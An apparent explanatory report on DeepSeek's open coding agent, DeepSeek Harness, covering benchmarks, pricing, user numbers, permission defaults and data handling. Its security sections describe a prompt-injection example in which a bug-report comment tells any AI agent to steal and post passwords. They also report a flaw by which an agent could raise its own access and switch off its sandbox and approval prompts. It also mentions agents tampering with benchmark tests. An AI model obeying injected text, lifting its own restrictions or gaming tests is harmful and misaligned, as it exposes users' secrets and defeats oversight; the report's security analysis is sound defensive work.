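The modified version solved 22 problems that the original failed and failed 8 that the original solved. If the changes made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6 percent of the time. Token use fell by 87.93 percent. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Harness Raises Coding Test Success as Token Use Falls 87.93%* (2026) reports that all of the saving was in input and that output rose from 3,830 to 4,530 tokens per problem. These totals include cached input in full, so a user's bill would not necessarily fall by the same percentage.

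The 14-point gain was measured on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba rather than DeepSeek. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a much stronger model from Xiaomi, it solved 95 of the 98 problems in the original harness and 96 in the modified one, while token use fell from 11,620 to 4,400 per problem. A good model has almost no room to improve on HumanEval, so the 14-point gain mostly reflects the trouble a weak model had with the original harness.

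HumanEval works as a test of overhead. A capable model should need very few steps to write one short function, so using nearly 100,000 tokens per problem is wasteful. But the problems don't require an agent to search a large project or remember an instruction for hours, so a harness that does well on them may still be poor at the work people use Claude Code for.

The stored actions explain only part of the improvement. Jiang and colleagues also changed how the harness manages context and finishes a task. They could attribute 147 of the 539 eliminated requests directly to a stored action. The average remaining request also shrank from about 9,900 tokens to 2,700.

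A separate experiment on 257 basic Python problems from the MBPP benchmark changed only whether the stored actions were switched on. Switching them on cut token use by 18.62 percent, but the agent solved four fewer problems. The method therefore seems useful for saving tokens, while the extra HumanEval solutions probably came from the other changes.

### Other companies' models in DeepSeek Harness

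The preprint also contains some of the best comparisons of DeepSeek Harness and Codex, because it includes results for the unmodified versions of both. Each row below compares the two harnesses running the same model. MiniWoB++ is a set of small exercises in using web pages, such as clicking buttons, and is included only because its results cover OpenAI's model.

| Model and test | DeepSeek Harness | Codex |
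|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, HumanEval | 71.43% | 90.82% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, HumanEval | 96.94% | 93.88% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, MBPP | 97.67% | 96.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniWoB++ | 98.33% | 87.50% |

Neither DeepSeek Harness nor Codex did better in every comparison. The small Qwen model solved 19 fewer HumanEval problems in DeepSeek Harness than in Codex, while the stronger MiMo solved three more. With MiMo, DeepSeek Harness used 11,620 tokens per HumanEval problem, compared with 62,600 for Codex. Even OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the web exercises in DeepSeek Harness than in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

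These results may mean that small models struggle in DeepSeek Harness and strong ones don't. Another small Qwen model also did badly there, completing 5.31 percent of a harder set of web tasks, compared with 14.84 percent in the study's basic harness. But Qwen's MBPP scores in DeepSeek Harness and Codex were only about a point and a half apart, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Jiang and colleagues had also told every agent to save tokens, which may have affected some models more than others. The results do show that a harness can be worse for one model and better for another, so a single ranking of harnesses may not be very informative.

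### V4.1 and the newest competitors

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 9 September. According to Build Fast with AI, DeepSeek reported scores of 90.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 74.2 on DeepSWE 1.1 and 88.1 on CyberGym. All three are higher than V4-Pro-0813's scores from a month earlier, although the two DeepSWE scores are from different versions of the benchmark.

Vals AI measured V4.1 Flash at 74.53 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 16 points below DeepSeek's figure. Their measurements of the improvement since V4-Flash-0731 were much closer, at 7.9 points in DeepSeek's tests and 7.5 in Vals AI's. A tester who keeps the same set-up can evidently measure progress fairly well even when the scores differ from other testers' scores.

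By then the best models were solving about 90 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.1, so it could no longer separate them clearly. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 harder tasks. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* reports that, by DeepSeek's figures, V4.1 Flash scored 31.2 percent on these tasks at its release and 42.3 percent after an update on 17 October. Morph's *Best AI Model for Coding (September 2026)* (2026) reports Anthropic's September results, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent, GPT-6 Astra 57.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 55.8. DeepSeek and Anthropic may have used different harnesses and settings, but DeepSeek was probably further behind the leaders than the older benchmark suggested.

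There appears to be no like-for-like comparison of DeepSeek Harness with its newest competitors, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.2 and Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores the companies announced themselves can't be compared reliably, since even two testers using the same model and harness got scores 24 points apart. A fair test would give every product the same tasks, computers and time limit, and run each task several times.

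It would also have to check for cheating, because the tasks and solutions of public benchmarks are often online. For its index of coding agents, Artificial Analysis has a second agent read every successful Terminal-Bench attempt and gives zero to any that copied a published solution or tampered with the tests. DeepSeek doesn't mention such a check in the notes on its August scores.

Artificial Analysis has also designed a comparison of harnesses that would run two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, in each harness at maximum reasoning, mostly with default settings. In late November, its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* still listed the results as "Coming soon". The results should help developers choose a harness for a model they already use. They won't show which company has the best complete product, because the comparison omits Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

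## August to November 2026: prices, the desktop app and the number of users

DeepSeek gives the harness away and charges for the model, so it earns money when developers use the harness with its API. If they connect the harness to Claude or GPT instead, they pay Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek allowed this from the first release, and three days after that release it raised its own prices to several times their previous level.

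### Why DeepSeek let rivals' models in

登顶可选 (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness 背后，梁文锋的野心* ("Liang Wenfeng's ambition behind DeepSeek Harness"), treats the harness and the model as complements, goods that people use together. A free harness makes agents cheaper to build. More agents make more requests to models, and DeepSeek can compete for those requests on quality and price. Suppose a harness that accepted only DeepSeek's models would attract one million users, and an open one four million. If users spend about the same on average, the open harness earns DeepSeek more when over a quarter of its users choose DeepSeek's models.

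The essay also describes a longer-term benefit. A team that has built plugins, skills and workflows on the harness can change the model and keep everything else, which makes it easier to leave DeepSeek's model but harder to leave its harness. If enough teams build on the harness, it becomes a standard layer that other developers write for first. DeepSeek describes the repository more modestly, as an example and a source of inspiration that the community doesn't have to follow.

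The less flattering reading is that DeepSeek gave up a good way to keep customers. Most developers who like Claude Code also pay for Claude, while those who like DeepSeek Harness can switch to another company's model in the settings. The licence also lets a competitor copy the harness, make its own model the default and pay DeepSeek nothing.

But DeepSeek had less to give up than Anthropic would have. Its weights are open, so other hosts were already selling access to V4, and DeepSeek had long encouraged people to run V4 in Claude Code. The Batch reports that in August DeepSeek also made its API accept OpenAI's newer request format, so that Codex could use its models after the user ran a setup script. In September it named two other agents, WorkBuddy and OpenCode, as official partners for V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek was already selling tokens through almost everyone's harness, and locking its own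 would have gone against that practice.

Choosing between the two readings requires knowing what share of harness users pay DeepSeek. That share can't be calculated from DeepSeek's published user count, which covers only people who use DeepSeek's own API.

### The price rise of 16 August

DeepSeek announced the new prices together with the final V4-Pro, and they took effect at 16:00 UTC on 16 August (midnight in Beijing). DeepSeek (2026) presented the change as introducing peak and off-peak rates, with a 50 percent reduction outside peak hours. Even the off-peak rates were well above the old ones. Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) called the increase a break from the long price war among Chinese AI developers.

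An earlier DeepSeek page lists the old rates for V4-Pro, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* confirms the new ones. The last row shows the cost of an example session with 10 million input tokens, 95 percent of them cached, and 100,000 output tokens.

| V4-Pro, US dollars per million tokens | Before | Peak | Off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.435 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| Cached input | 0.003625 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
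| Output | 0.87 | 3.96 | 1.98 |
| **Whole example session** | **0.34** | **1.47** | **0.74** |

The session has 9.5 million cached tokens, 0.5 million new ones and 0.1 million of output, so at peak hours it costs

$$9.5\times 0.044+0.5\times 1.32+0.1\times 3.96\approx 1.47$$

dollars, a little over four times as much as before.

Peak hours run from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, Monday to Friday. These 35 hours a week cover most of the Chinese working day. In the United States both periods fall in the evening or at night, so most American office work is billed at the lower rate. In Berlin the second period takes up most of the morning.

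登顶可选 reports that DeepSeek's stated reason was to allocate its computing resources better, and points out that the scheme suits agents. A person chatting with a model wants an immediate answer, but an agent can often run a long set of tests or sort many documents at night, and the harness can schedule such work.

### Why the cached rate matters so much

Most of an agent's input is repeated text. In the example session, cached tokens outnumber new ones 19 to 1. Cached tokens accounted for about 10 percent of the old bill and account for 28 percent of the new one at peak hours, because DeepSeek multiplied the cached rate by 12 and the rate for new input by three.

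The increase was therefore largest for people whose harness used the cache best. If 99 percent of the input is cached, the cost of the session rises from about 17 cents to 96 cents, nearly six times as much. Caching is still worthwhile, since the session would cost $13.60 at peak hours without it.

Comparing only the rates for new input and output can be badly misleading. In August, Z.ai, another Chinese developer, charged $1.40 for new input and $4.40 for output for its GLM-5.3 model, not much more than V4-Pro's peak rates. But it charged $0.26 for cached input, nearly six times DeepSeek's rate, so the example session would have cost $3.61 with GLM-5.3.

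Yotta Labs, which resells access to models, offers V4-Pro at a flat $0.99 for input and $2.97 for output, with no separate rate for cached text. If it bills repeated input in full, as the price list implies, the session would cost about $10.20, seven times as much as from DeepSeek at peak, even though the listed prices look like a discount on DeepSeek's peak prices. The cached rate therefore gives agent users a good reason to stay with DeepSeek's own API, although the harness doesn't require it.

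### Lower prices in September

On 10 September, Beijing time, DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with the cheaper V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek (2026) noted that cache charges often make up a large part of an agent's cost. The new model needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk storage that the previous generation needed for cached text. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) puts the stored data at 890 bytes per token, so a full conversation of a million tokens takes up less than a gigabyte.

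Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, likewise stressed the cached rate, because an agent working on one project may reread far more text than it reads for the first time. Cached input to V4.1-Flash costs a fiftieth as much as new input.

| US dollars per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output | Example session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
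| V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| V4.1-Flash, peak | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| V4-Pro, peak | 1.32 | 0.044 | 3.96 | 1.47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 | 3.61 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, whose prices Yotta Labs dates to 22 September, is cheaper than V4.1-Flash for output and new input at any hour. DeepSeek is cheaper only for cached input, which is enough to make the example session slightly cheaper with DeepSeek off-peak. At peak hours, the session is much cheaper with Luna.

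The September cut also reversed only part of the August rise. V4.1-Flash costs less than V4-Flash did after 16 August, but until then V4-Flash cost $0.14 for new input, $0.0028 for cached input and $0.28 for output at any time of day. V4.1-Flash's off-peak input rates are almost back to that level, but its output rate is still more than twice as high.

DeepSeek had also planned to retire V4-Pro. From 14 September, it would have sent every V4-Pro request to V4.1-Flash, at V4.1-Flash's lower price, until a V4.1-Pro was ready. It dropped the plan before that date and kept V4-Pro on sale at its August rates. The switch would have saved developers money, but companies that had tested their software with V4-Pro might not have wanted to change models suddenly. V4.1-Flash was also worse at some questions that depend on general knowledge.

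### What the same work costs with OpenAI and Anthropic

Comparing sessions of equal length is a simplification, since one model may need twice as many tokens as another for the same job. Artificial Analysis measures the cost per task on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations of economically useful work. Before the price rise, V4-Flash cost $0.03 per task and OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.05, as *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports. After it, The Batch gave these figures, all at maximum reasoning:

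| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | $0.05 |
| V4-Flash-0731 | 52 | $0.11 |
| V4-Pro-0813 | 53 | $0.25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | $0.68 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | $2.34 |

So DeepSeek was no longer the cheapest choice for this level of performance, because it had raised its prices shortly after OpenAI cut its own. The figure of 11 cents probably reflects peak rates, because V4-Flash's off-peak rates were at most 2.5 times the old ones, too small an increase to turn 3 cents into 11. Off-peak, the same tasks should have cost 5 or 6 cents, about the same as with Luna.

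DeepSeek was still far cheaper than Anthropic's best models. Claude Opus 5 cost about nine times as much per task as V4-Pro, though it scored ten points higher. A saving of two dollars doesn't matter much if the cheaper model fails and a programmer has to spend an hour repairing the result.

These costs also differ from the price of using Claude Code or Codex, because Anthropic and OpenAI both sell monthly subscriptions that include their coding agents, and a heavy subscriber can pay much less per task than the API rates suggest. DeepSeek Harness has no subscription and no free token allowance, according to Amplifying, so the user pays for every request. This is a good deal for someone who uses an agent twice a month, but someone who runs several all day may prefer a fixed bill.

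### The desktop app and the public preview

DeepSeek released a desktop version of the harness on 29 September for 64-bit Windows and for Macs with Apple chips. People can download it like any other program, whereas the August version required Node.js and a typed command. The browser version is still available, and both are free.

DeepSeek now describes the harness as in "public preview worldwide", whereas the August release was a preview for developers. The software is still unfinished, and DeepSeek warns plugin authors that its core plugins and interfaces are changing, so the new label mainly means that DeepSeek wants a wider audience.

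The app is also meant for a wider range of work. The example sessions on DeepSeek's product page include quarterly summary slides, a sales report, data analysis and plugin development. The app can preview Word documents, spreadsheets, PDFs and web pages as well as code, and users ask for changes in the conversation. It is much closer to the "desktop agent product" in the May job listings than the August release was.

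The harness can use the same agent loop for a sales report as for the `label` function, but a sales report usually lacks the tests that often expose a bad edit in a software project. If the agent adds up the wrong column, the model gets no error message, and someone has to notice the mistake in the preview. Fidanov's broken dictation was this kind of problem, which office users will probably run into more often than programmers.

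DeepSeek also offers official plugins for scheduled tasks, voice input and teams of agents, all of which it marks as experimental. In its demonstration of scheduling, a user asks for a summary of the week's project notes every Friday at 17:00 Beijing time, which is within peak hours. Running the task just after 18:00 would halve the cost of its tokens.

### GitHub stars and downloads

By 18 August, five days after the release, the repository had about 152,000 GitHub stars, according to 登顶可选. Amplifying listed 277,376 around 9 November. More than half of those stars came in the first five days, at about 30,000 a day, and the rest came at roughly 1,500 a day. CodeWhale had about 34,000 stars in late May.

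Stars mostly measure how many programmers heard about the launch and found it interesting. They say little about how many still use the software.

Amplifying also counted 826,548 downloads in a week from npm, the public library from which Node.js installs software. One person can download the package several times, and automated systems may download it again for every test. The figure also leaves out the desktop app and any copies from mirror sites, so the number of users could be higher or lower than the download count.

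There is an estimate of Claude Code's share of public commits on GitHub, but Amplifying could find no equivalent for DeepSeek Harness, because the harness commits its work under the developer's own name and leaves no mark identifying it.

### What DeepSeek's user figures count

DeepSeek published its first user figures on the evening of 5 November, in Chinese, and repeated them in a post on X three days later. 杨亮 (2026) reports the Chinese statement for the news site DoNews in *DeepSeek Harness：日活跃用户达 154 万、日消耗 Token 约 92 万亿*. As of 4 November, the harness had 1.54 million daily active users and used about 92 trillion tokens a day. Developers outside DeepSeek had made about 35,000 plugins, and around 60 percent of active users had made or installed at least one.

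The user count covers people on DeepSeek's official API, including those who use the harness for office work as well as programming. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026), a Bloomberg story, also defines the count as users who connect to DeepSeek's own servers. The total number of users must be higher, because the count leaves out anyone who runs the harness only with Claude, GPT or a model on their own computer. The numbers come from DeepSeek, and nobody has audited them.

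DeepSeek also gave two earlier figures, 271,000 for 30 September and 429,000 for 7 October. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Harness首次披露* (2026) describes the September figure as a seven-day average and the November figure as a count for one day, but Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026) treats all three as weekly. If TMTPost is right, the figures somewhat overstate the growth, because 4 November was a Wednesday and the earlier averages include weekends.

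The October figure is also unusual because it covers China's National Day holiday, when most offices are closed. Part of the later rise was probably people returning to work. But neither problem comes close to explaining a nearly sixfold increase in five weeks. The desktop app probably helped a lot, since only the last two days of the September average came after its release. DeepSeek also updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, so the app may not account for the whole increase.

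### Sixty million tokens per person

Dividing 92 trillion tokens by 1.54 million users gives about 60 million tokens per user per day. *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, makes the same calculation. It quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime, who takes the figure as a sign that people are giving agents longer tasks to do on their own.

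An agent can easily use 60 million tokens in a day, far more than anyone could read or write. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the harness resends the whole conversation each time, one conversation uses 60 million tokens after about 244 steps. By then it is 488,000 tokens long, which still fits in the context window. DeepSeek almost certainly counts cached tokens, and if so, almost all of the total is repeated text.

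An average of 60 million tokens a day is still high for ordinary use. Composio's test tasks took 88,562 tokens each in DeepSeek Harness, so 60 million would cover more than 670 of them. A minority of users probably account for most of the tokens because they run agents for hours or automatically. If a tenth of the users consumed nine tenths of the total, the others would average under 7 million a day.

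For this reason, token totals are a poor measure of useful work. A harness that re-sent less text could do the same jobs with far fewer tokens, as the October preprint's modified version did. Token totals are a better measure of DeepSeek's sales. The daily total equals about 9.1 million of the example sessions, which would bring in about $1.5 million a day at V4.1-Flash's off-peak rates and $3 million at peak rates, or one to two dollars per user. That would be roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion a year.

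This estimate assumes that everyone uses V4.1-Flash, pays full price and has 95 percent of their input cached. With 99 percent cached, the off-peak amount would fall by about a third, while each V4-Pro user would raise it. The estimate also excludes DeepSeek's cost of running the model. Still, it shows that a free harness can bring in substantial revenue through model use, though well below the $2.5 billion run-rate revenue that Anthropic reported for Claude Code in February.

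### Plugins

The 35,000 plugins are the best evidence so far that the harness could become a standard layer. Koishi gathered a little over 4,000 in four years. But a user in Creator mode can have a model write a plugin in minutes, so the 35,000 may include many small experiments that nobody maintains.

DeepSeek plans an official marketplace where authors can publish plugins and users can find them. Until now, its product page has linked to a list of tagged projects on GitHub. DeepSeek also wants to make the plugin interfaces more stable and promote good plugins. It may give authors grants of tokens, but has not yet set the rules. The grants would encourage authors to build and test with DeepSeek's models, which is a gentler way to keep customers than locking the harness.

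### Claude Code, Codex and the Chinese competition

OpenAI reported more than 4 million weekly Codex users in April, a count that includes people who used it only once that week. If the average user worked with Codex on three days out of seven, that would mean about 1.7 million users a day. DeepSeek Harness may therefore have had roughly as many daily users in November as Codex had in April, but Codex has had half a year to grow since then. Anthropic's February announcement gave Claude Code's revenue but not its number of users.

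DeepSeek also has large competitors at home. Zhang cites the research firm QuestMobile for the number of people who used each of four Chinese work agents in September:

| Agent | Company | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | Tencent | 32.4 million |
| Dazi | Baidu | 9.8 million |
| Qwen Office | Alibaba | 7.9 million |
| Doubao Work | ByteDance | 2.0 million |

DeepSeek Harness certainly had fewer monthly users than WorkBuddy in September. Even if a different 271,000 people had used it on each of the month's 30 days, the total would have been only 8.1 million. By November its daily count was too high for this calculation to show which product had more monthly users. WorkBuddy includes a programming tool, CodeBuddy, and supports V4.1-Flash, so DeepSeek can also earn money from the users of its biggest Chinese competitor.

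Z.ai competes more directly for programmers. It has its own development environment, ZCode, and sells coding subscriptions for $18 to $168 a month. Its GLM-5.3 model scored higher than V4-Pro on Artificial Analysis's index but cost almost three times as much per task. DeepSeek Harness can also run Z.ai's models, so a developer who prefers GLM-5.3 can use it in DeepSeek's software and pay Z.ai for the tokens.

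## August to November 2026: what the agent may do on a user's machine and where the data goes

By November, about 1.5 million people a day were letting DeepSeek Harness run commands, read files and use the internet on their computers. Its default settings limit which files it can change but not what it can read or send elsewhere, so a user's privacy depends heavily on what the model does with that access and on the companies that receive the data.

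### Commands and hostile text

A coding agent runs commands, so a mistake that would only produce a wrong answer from a chatbot without tools can delete a folder or damage a database.

An agent also reads text written by strangers, such as web pages, bug reports and software documentation. Some of this text may contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The model receives the user's request and the strangers' text in one input, and has to work out which sentences are instructions to follow and which are only information.

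A developer might ask the agent to fix a bug described in a public report, where someone has added a comment telling any AI agent that reads the page to find the passwords on the computer and post them to a website. A good model will usually ignore the comment, but an attacker can try many wordings on many users and needs only one attempt to succeed.

DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* acknowledges that the agent may follow commands hidden in what it reads, even when they conflict with its task. It recommends running the harness in a virtual machine or container with few privileges, keeping confidential information away from it, and requiring human approval for any significant change. This is sound advice, but the standard installation command starts the harness directly on the user's computer, and someone who downloaded the desktop app to make a sales report probably doesn't know how to set up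 a virtual machine.

### What the default settings allow

The harness has three permission levels, which Varshisth lists as read-only, workspace-write and danger-full-access. The workspace is the project folder the user selects. Workspace-write is the default, and the desktop app shows it as "Workspace Write" under the message box.

At this level, the operating system confines the agent's commands to a sandbox. The harness asks for approval only when a command requests more access than the session has. The table combines the documentation quoted in The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) with a point from Verdent about other running programs.

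| Action by the agent | Default setting |
|---|---|
| Change a file in the workspace or a temporary folder | Allowed without asking |
| Change a file anywhere else | Blocked unless the user approves wider access |
| Read a file outside the workspace | Allowed without asking |
| Send data over the internet | Allowed without asking |
| See which other programs are running | Allowed without asking |

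If the model obeyed the comment in the bug report, it could read a password file and send it to someone else without triggering a prompt. The default therefore protects files from damage much better than from theft.

Codex is stricter here. In the mode OpenAI recommends for most tasks, it can also edit files in the workspace, but it asks before using the internet or going outside the workspace. This interrupts the user more often, since programming often involves downloading packages and looking things up. People who see the same question many times a day also tend to stop reading it. DeepSeek's product page lists an experimental plugin called "Auto approval review", which presumably has a model judge some of these requests for the user.

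In one clearly cautious part of DeepSeek's design, the harness does not run a command if the user has chosen a confined level and the computer has no working sandbox.

Users who want stronger separation can use a plugin from Blaxel that runs the agent's commands and file operations in an isolated cloud machine. The conversation, model requests and passwords stay with the harness on the user's own computer. The plugin checks for conflicts before it copies changed files back. A harmful command would damage only the cloud copy, but the user has to trust Blaxel with the project files.

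### The flaw that let the agent switch off its sandbox

For the first two weeks after release, the agent could remove its own restrictions. The browser page controls the harness through a web server, which by default listens at 127.0.0.1, an address that other computers can't reach. But the agent's commands run on the same computer, and the server didn't check who was sending it requests. A command could therefore raise the agent's session to full access, which turned off the sandbox and the approval prompts.

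According to The Hacker News, this worked on a default installation if the agent read hostile text and followed it. OX Research, the security firm that reported the flaw, compared two sessions with the same default settings. In one, the agent raised its own access. Both sessions then ran the same command to write outside the workspace. The write succeeded only in the session with raised access, so the sandbox itself worked, but the agent could lift its restrictions.

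Outsiders could use the same weakness to control the agent and download its stored conversations, but only if the user had made the server reachable from elsewhere, for example through a tunnel for remote work. *突发！DeepSeek Harness被曝存在极危漏洞* (AI普瑞斯, 2026) reported that the Chinese security company QiAnXin warned about this on 25 August and rated the danger 9.8 out of 10. A working demonstration of the attack was already public, but QiAnXin had seen no sign of anyone using it against real targets.

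DeepSeek fixed the flaw on 27 August. The security firm VulnCheck published the formal record, CVE-2026-82533, on 8 September, with a severity score of 9.4. QiAnXin's warning almost certainly describes the same flaw, because it concerns the same version and the same faulty check. The two scores come from different versions of the rating scale, so the gap between them means little.

OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026), a copy of that record in a public vulnerability database, lists 0.1.2-alpha.1 as the first fixed version. According to The Hacker News, the first fixed release on npm, where most users would have got the software, was 0.1.2-alpha.2. Anyone still running an August version should install something newer than either.

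The flaw was less serious for a typical user than these scores indicate. Most people's servers weren't reachable from outside, and an agent on the default settings could already read private files and send them away, so the flaw mainly added the ability to change files anywhere in the user's account. That is still serious, because an attacker could use it to install software that keeps running after the agent has finished. The flaw also shows that accepting connections only from the same computer is weak protection when the untrusted program runs on that computer.

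Nobody appears to have published a thorough independent audit of DeepSeek Harness by early December. OX Research and QiAnXin each described a specific weakness, but their findings don't establish how many others remain. Agentpedia, an online guide, recommends first trying the harness on an isolated computer with fake passwords, a disposable project and restricted internet access. It advises against giving the harness production access to source code, cloud accounts or customer data.

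### What a plugin can reach

The sandbox covers the commands the agent runs. A plugin's own code runs inside the harness, so it generally has the same access to the computer as the harness, and Cordis can't contain a malicious plugin.

The practical result was visible within three weeks of release. On 1 September, 李娜 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Harness 的插件体验短板*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, that the strictest safety setting had no effect and that an installed plugin could read the user's API key. Anyone with that key can run up charges on the user's account. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has changed this since, and there seems to be no formal severity rating for it.

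According to Atlas Cloud, the harness keeps keys in a separate file and puts only a reference to them in the main settings file. Users can therefore share their settings with colleagues without sharing the keys, but a plugin that can open the separate file can still read them.

Some plugins need wide access to work. Braintrust, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, has a plugin that records sessions, model steps and tool calls and sends them to Braintrust's service. Its users want this, but a malicious plugin could collect the same information without users' knowledge.

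Community plugins don't have to pass any check. Developers can add their own projects to the GitHub list that DeepSeek's product page links to, and in November Amplifying still described the official marketplace as planned. DeepSeek tells users to install only reviewed plugins from trusted sources, but doesn't say who should review them. At half an hour each, reading 35,000 plugins once would take one person nearly ten working years, and every update would need to be reviewed too.

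Outside developers have started building checks for plugins. PyPI's *dshpkg* describes a tool that downloads a plugin's code and scans it before installation. In a sample scan of an image-generation plugin, the tool flags an updater that can start other programs and list environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. An updater may legitimately do both, so the user still has to read the code or trust its author. A scan like this finds careless plugins more easily than malicious ones, because a malicious author can disguise the code.

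Agentpedia advises companies that need signed plugins to wait. A signature would let the harness check who published a plugin and whether anyone had altered it, but not whether the plugin was safe.

### What stays on the computer

DeepSeek's *Data Processing Statement* (2026) calls the harness "local-first". By default, conversations, tool results, file paths, attachments, logs and API keys stay on the user's device, and DeepSeek doesn't upload them without consent. DeepSeek may collect anonymised configuration information and lists of projects, but users can switch this collection off or send the data to a different address. Even an anonymised list of projects can be revealing, for instance if a folder is named after a client or an unannounced product.

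The harness keeps the log locally but still sends the conversation history to the model with every request, so the statement is easy to misread. If the agent opens a settings file that contains a database password, the provider receives the password in the next request and in every later one until the harness shortens the conversation.

### The session-log dispute

In late November a dispute began over whether DeepSeek receives more than this. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness Blamed for $1M Crypto Theft After Uploading Session Logs*, reports that a plugin called `dsh-session-log-deepseek`, which is on by default, attaches session-log data to every model request. Each request can carry up to 8 MiB of it, which is roughly two million tokens of English text, or about twice V4's context window.

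A security researcher known as ScarletKc read the code of version 0.2.2-rc.5, watched its network traffic, and found that the harness was sending conversation histories, standing instructions, file contents, command results and information about project folders. The project's documentation warns that the plugin may expose the working folder and the content of conversations. If the researcher's findings are right, they are hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's promise not to upload such data without consent, unless DeepSeek treats leaving the default on as consent.

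The dispute became public on 29 November, when 0xAA, the founder of the cryptocurrency education project WTF Academy, described the theft of money from 15 to 20 of a friend's digital wallets. The friend, who posts as Lee, first put the loss at about $500,000 and later at nearly $1 million. Lee had kept a wallet's private key in a file that the harness processed, and suspected that the log upload had led to the theft.

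Nobody has shown that the thief got the key this way. Malware on the computer, a malicious plugin or another service could also have leaked it, and Lee's is a single case. DeepSeek hadn't commented when Faisal's article appeared on 3 December. The article comes from a small outlet and its theft claim deserves caution, but other researchers can check its claims about the plugin because it gives the version and configuration.

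The upload also matters less to the theft than the headline suggests. If the agent read the key while using DeepSeek's API, it sent the key to DeepSeek in an ordinary request, with or without the plugin. Switching the plugin off, which Faisal calls the fix, would not have prevented that.

The log can still add information that the model no longer needs, such as early parts of a conversation that the harness has since replaced with a summary. This second, more complete record also raises the question of what DeepSeek does with it. If the user turns the plugin off and later turns it on again, the upload resumes from where it stopped, so turning it off doesn't permanently exclude old data. The safest course is to keep private keys where the agent can't read them.

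### Storage, training and the choice of provider

DeepSeek's general privacy policy names the company's Hangzhou business as responsible for personal data. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* reported that the chat service kept its data on servers in China. The policy doesn't cover people using applications that other developers build on the API. Those developers have to publish their own terms.

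*Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, a blog post by cncsmonster, compares DeepSeek's terms on training for its chat service and its API. The chat terms allow DeepSeek to train on what users write unless they opt out. The API terms, which are most relevant to harness users, let developers keep ownership of their input but neither allow nor rule out training on it, and offer no opt-out. Several competitors promise not to train on data from their paid APIs. A company with a duty of confidentiality can't rely on DeepSeek's API terms to keep its code out of training, although the terms don't prove that DeepSeek trains on customers' code.

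If the user connects the harness to another provider, that provider receives the conversation and its terms apply, but the data is not necessarily safer. 新浪网's *近200万条请求揭开AI隐私漏洞* (2026) reports that HD Moore, whom it identifies as chief research officer of the security firm Dragos, sent several AI providers nearly two million requests containing traceable bait, so that later use of the bait would reveal a leak. He found hackers stealing prompts and resellers leaking data, even where the service promised "zero data retention". Resellers are a particular concern for harness users looking for cheap tokens, because a reseller is one more company that can see every prompt.

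It is also unclear whether the session-log plugin stays active with other providers. Its name suggests that it works only with DeepSeek's API, but switching it off is still safer for users with sensitive projects.

Running the model on one's own hardware removes the outside provider. UC San Diego does this for its staff and students with a separate AI service, which runs open-weight models on campus computers and discards each prompt after answering it. If a model is unavailable, the service returns an error instead of sending private data to an outside company. It still logs times, model names and token counts.

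A company could connect DeepSeek Harness to a similar system, though V4-Pro is too large for most people's own computers. Web searches, plugins and DeepSeek's configuration reports can still send data out, so the company would have to restrict those too.

### What governments object to

Governments worried about DeepSeek's chat service well before the harness existed. Jitterbit's *Chinese GenAI Startup DeepSeek Sparks Global Privacy Debate* recounts that in January 2025 Italy's data protection authority gave the company 20 days to explain what personal data it collected, how it used the data for training and whether it stored the data in China. Italy then ordered the service blocked, and in February 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices. Jitterbit also cites a BBC report that the White House was considering the national security implications of DeepSeek's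 rise.

It counts somewhat in DeepSeek Harness's favor that its code is public and its users can choose any model. ScarletKc could read the code and identify the log plugin, which would have been harder with a closed product. An American company can avoid sending DeepSeek any conversations by running the harness with an American model and turning off the uploads.

Users can't tell from open code what a provider does with the data it receives, and no one can read a model's parameters the way a programmer reads source code. CrowdStrike (2025), an American security company, found that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote less secure code when a request mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. The finding doesn't show that DeepSeek intended this, and R1 is a generation older than the V4 models that most harness users run. A company that hosted such a model itself would keep its data private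 but still get the same insecure code.

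## October and November 2026: the Super-Agent prototype for software teams

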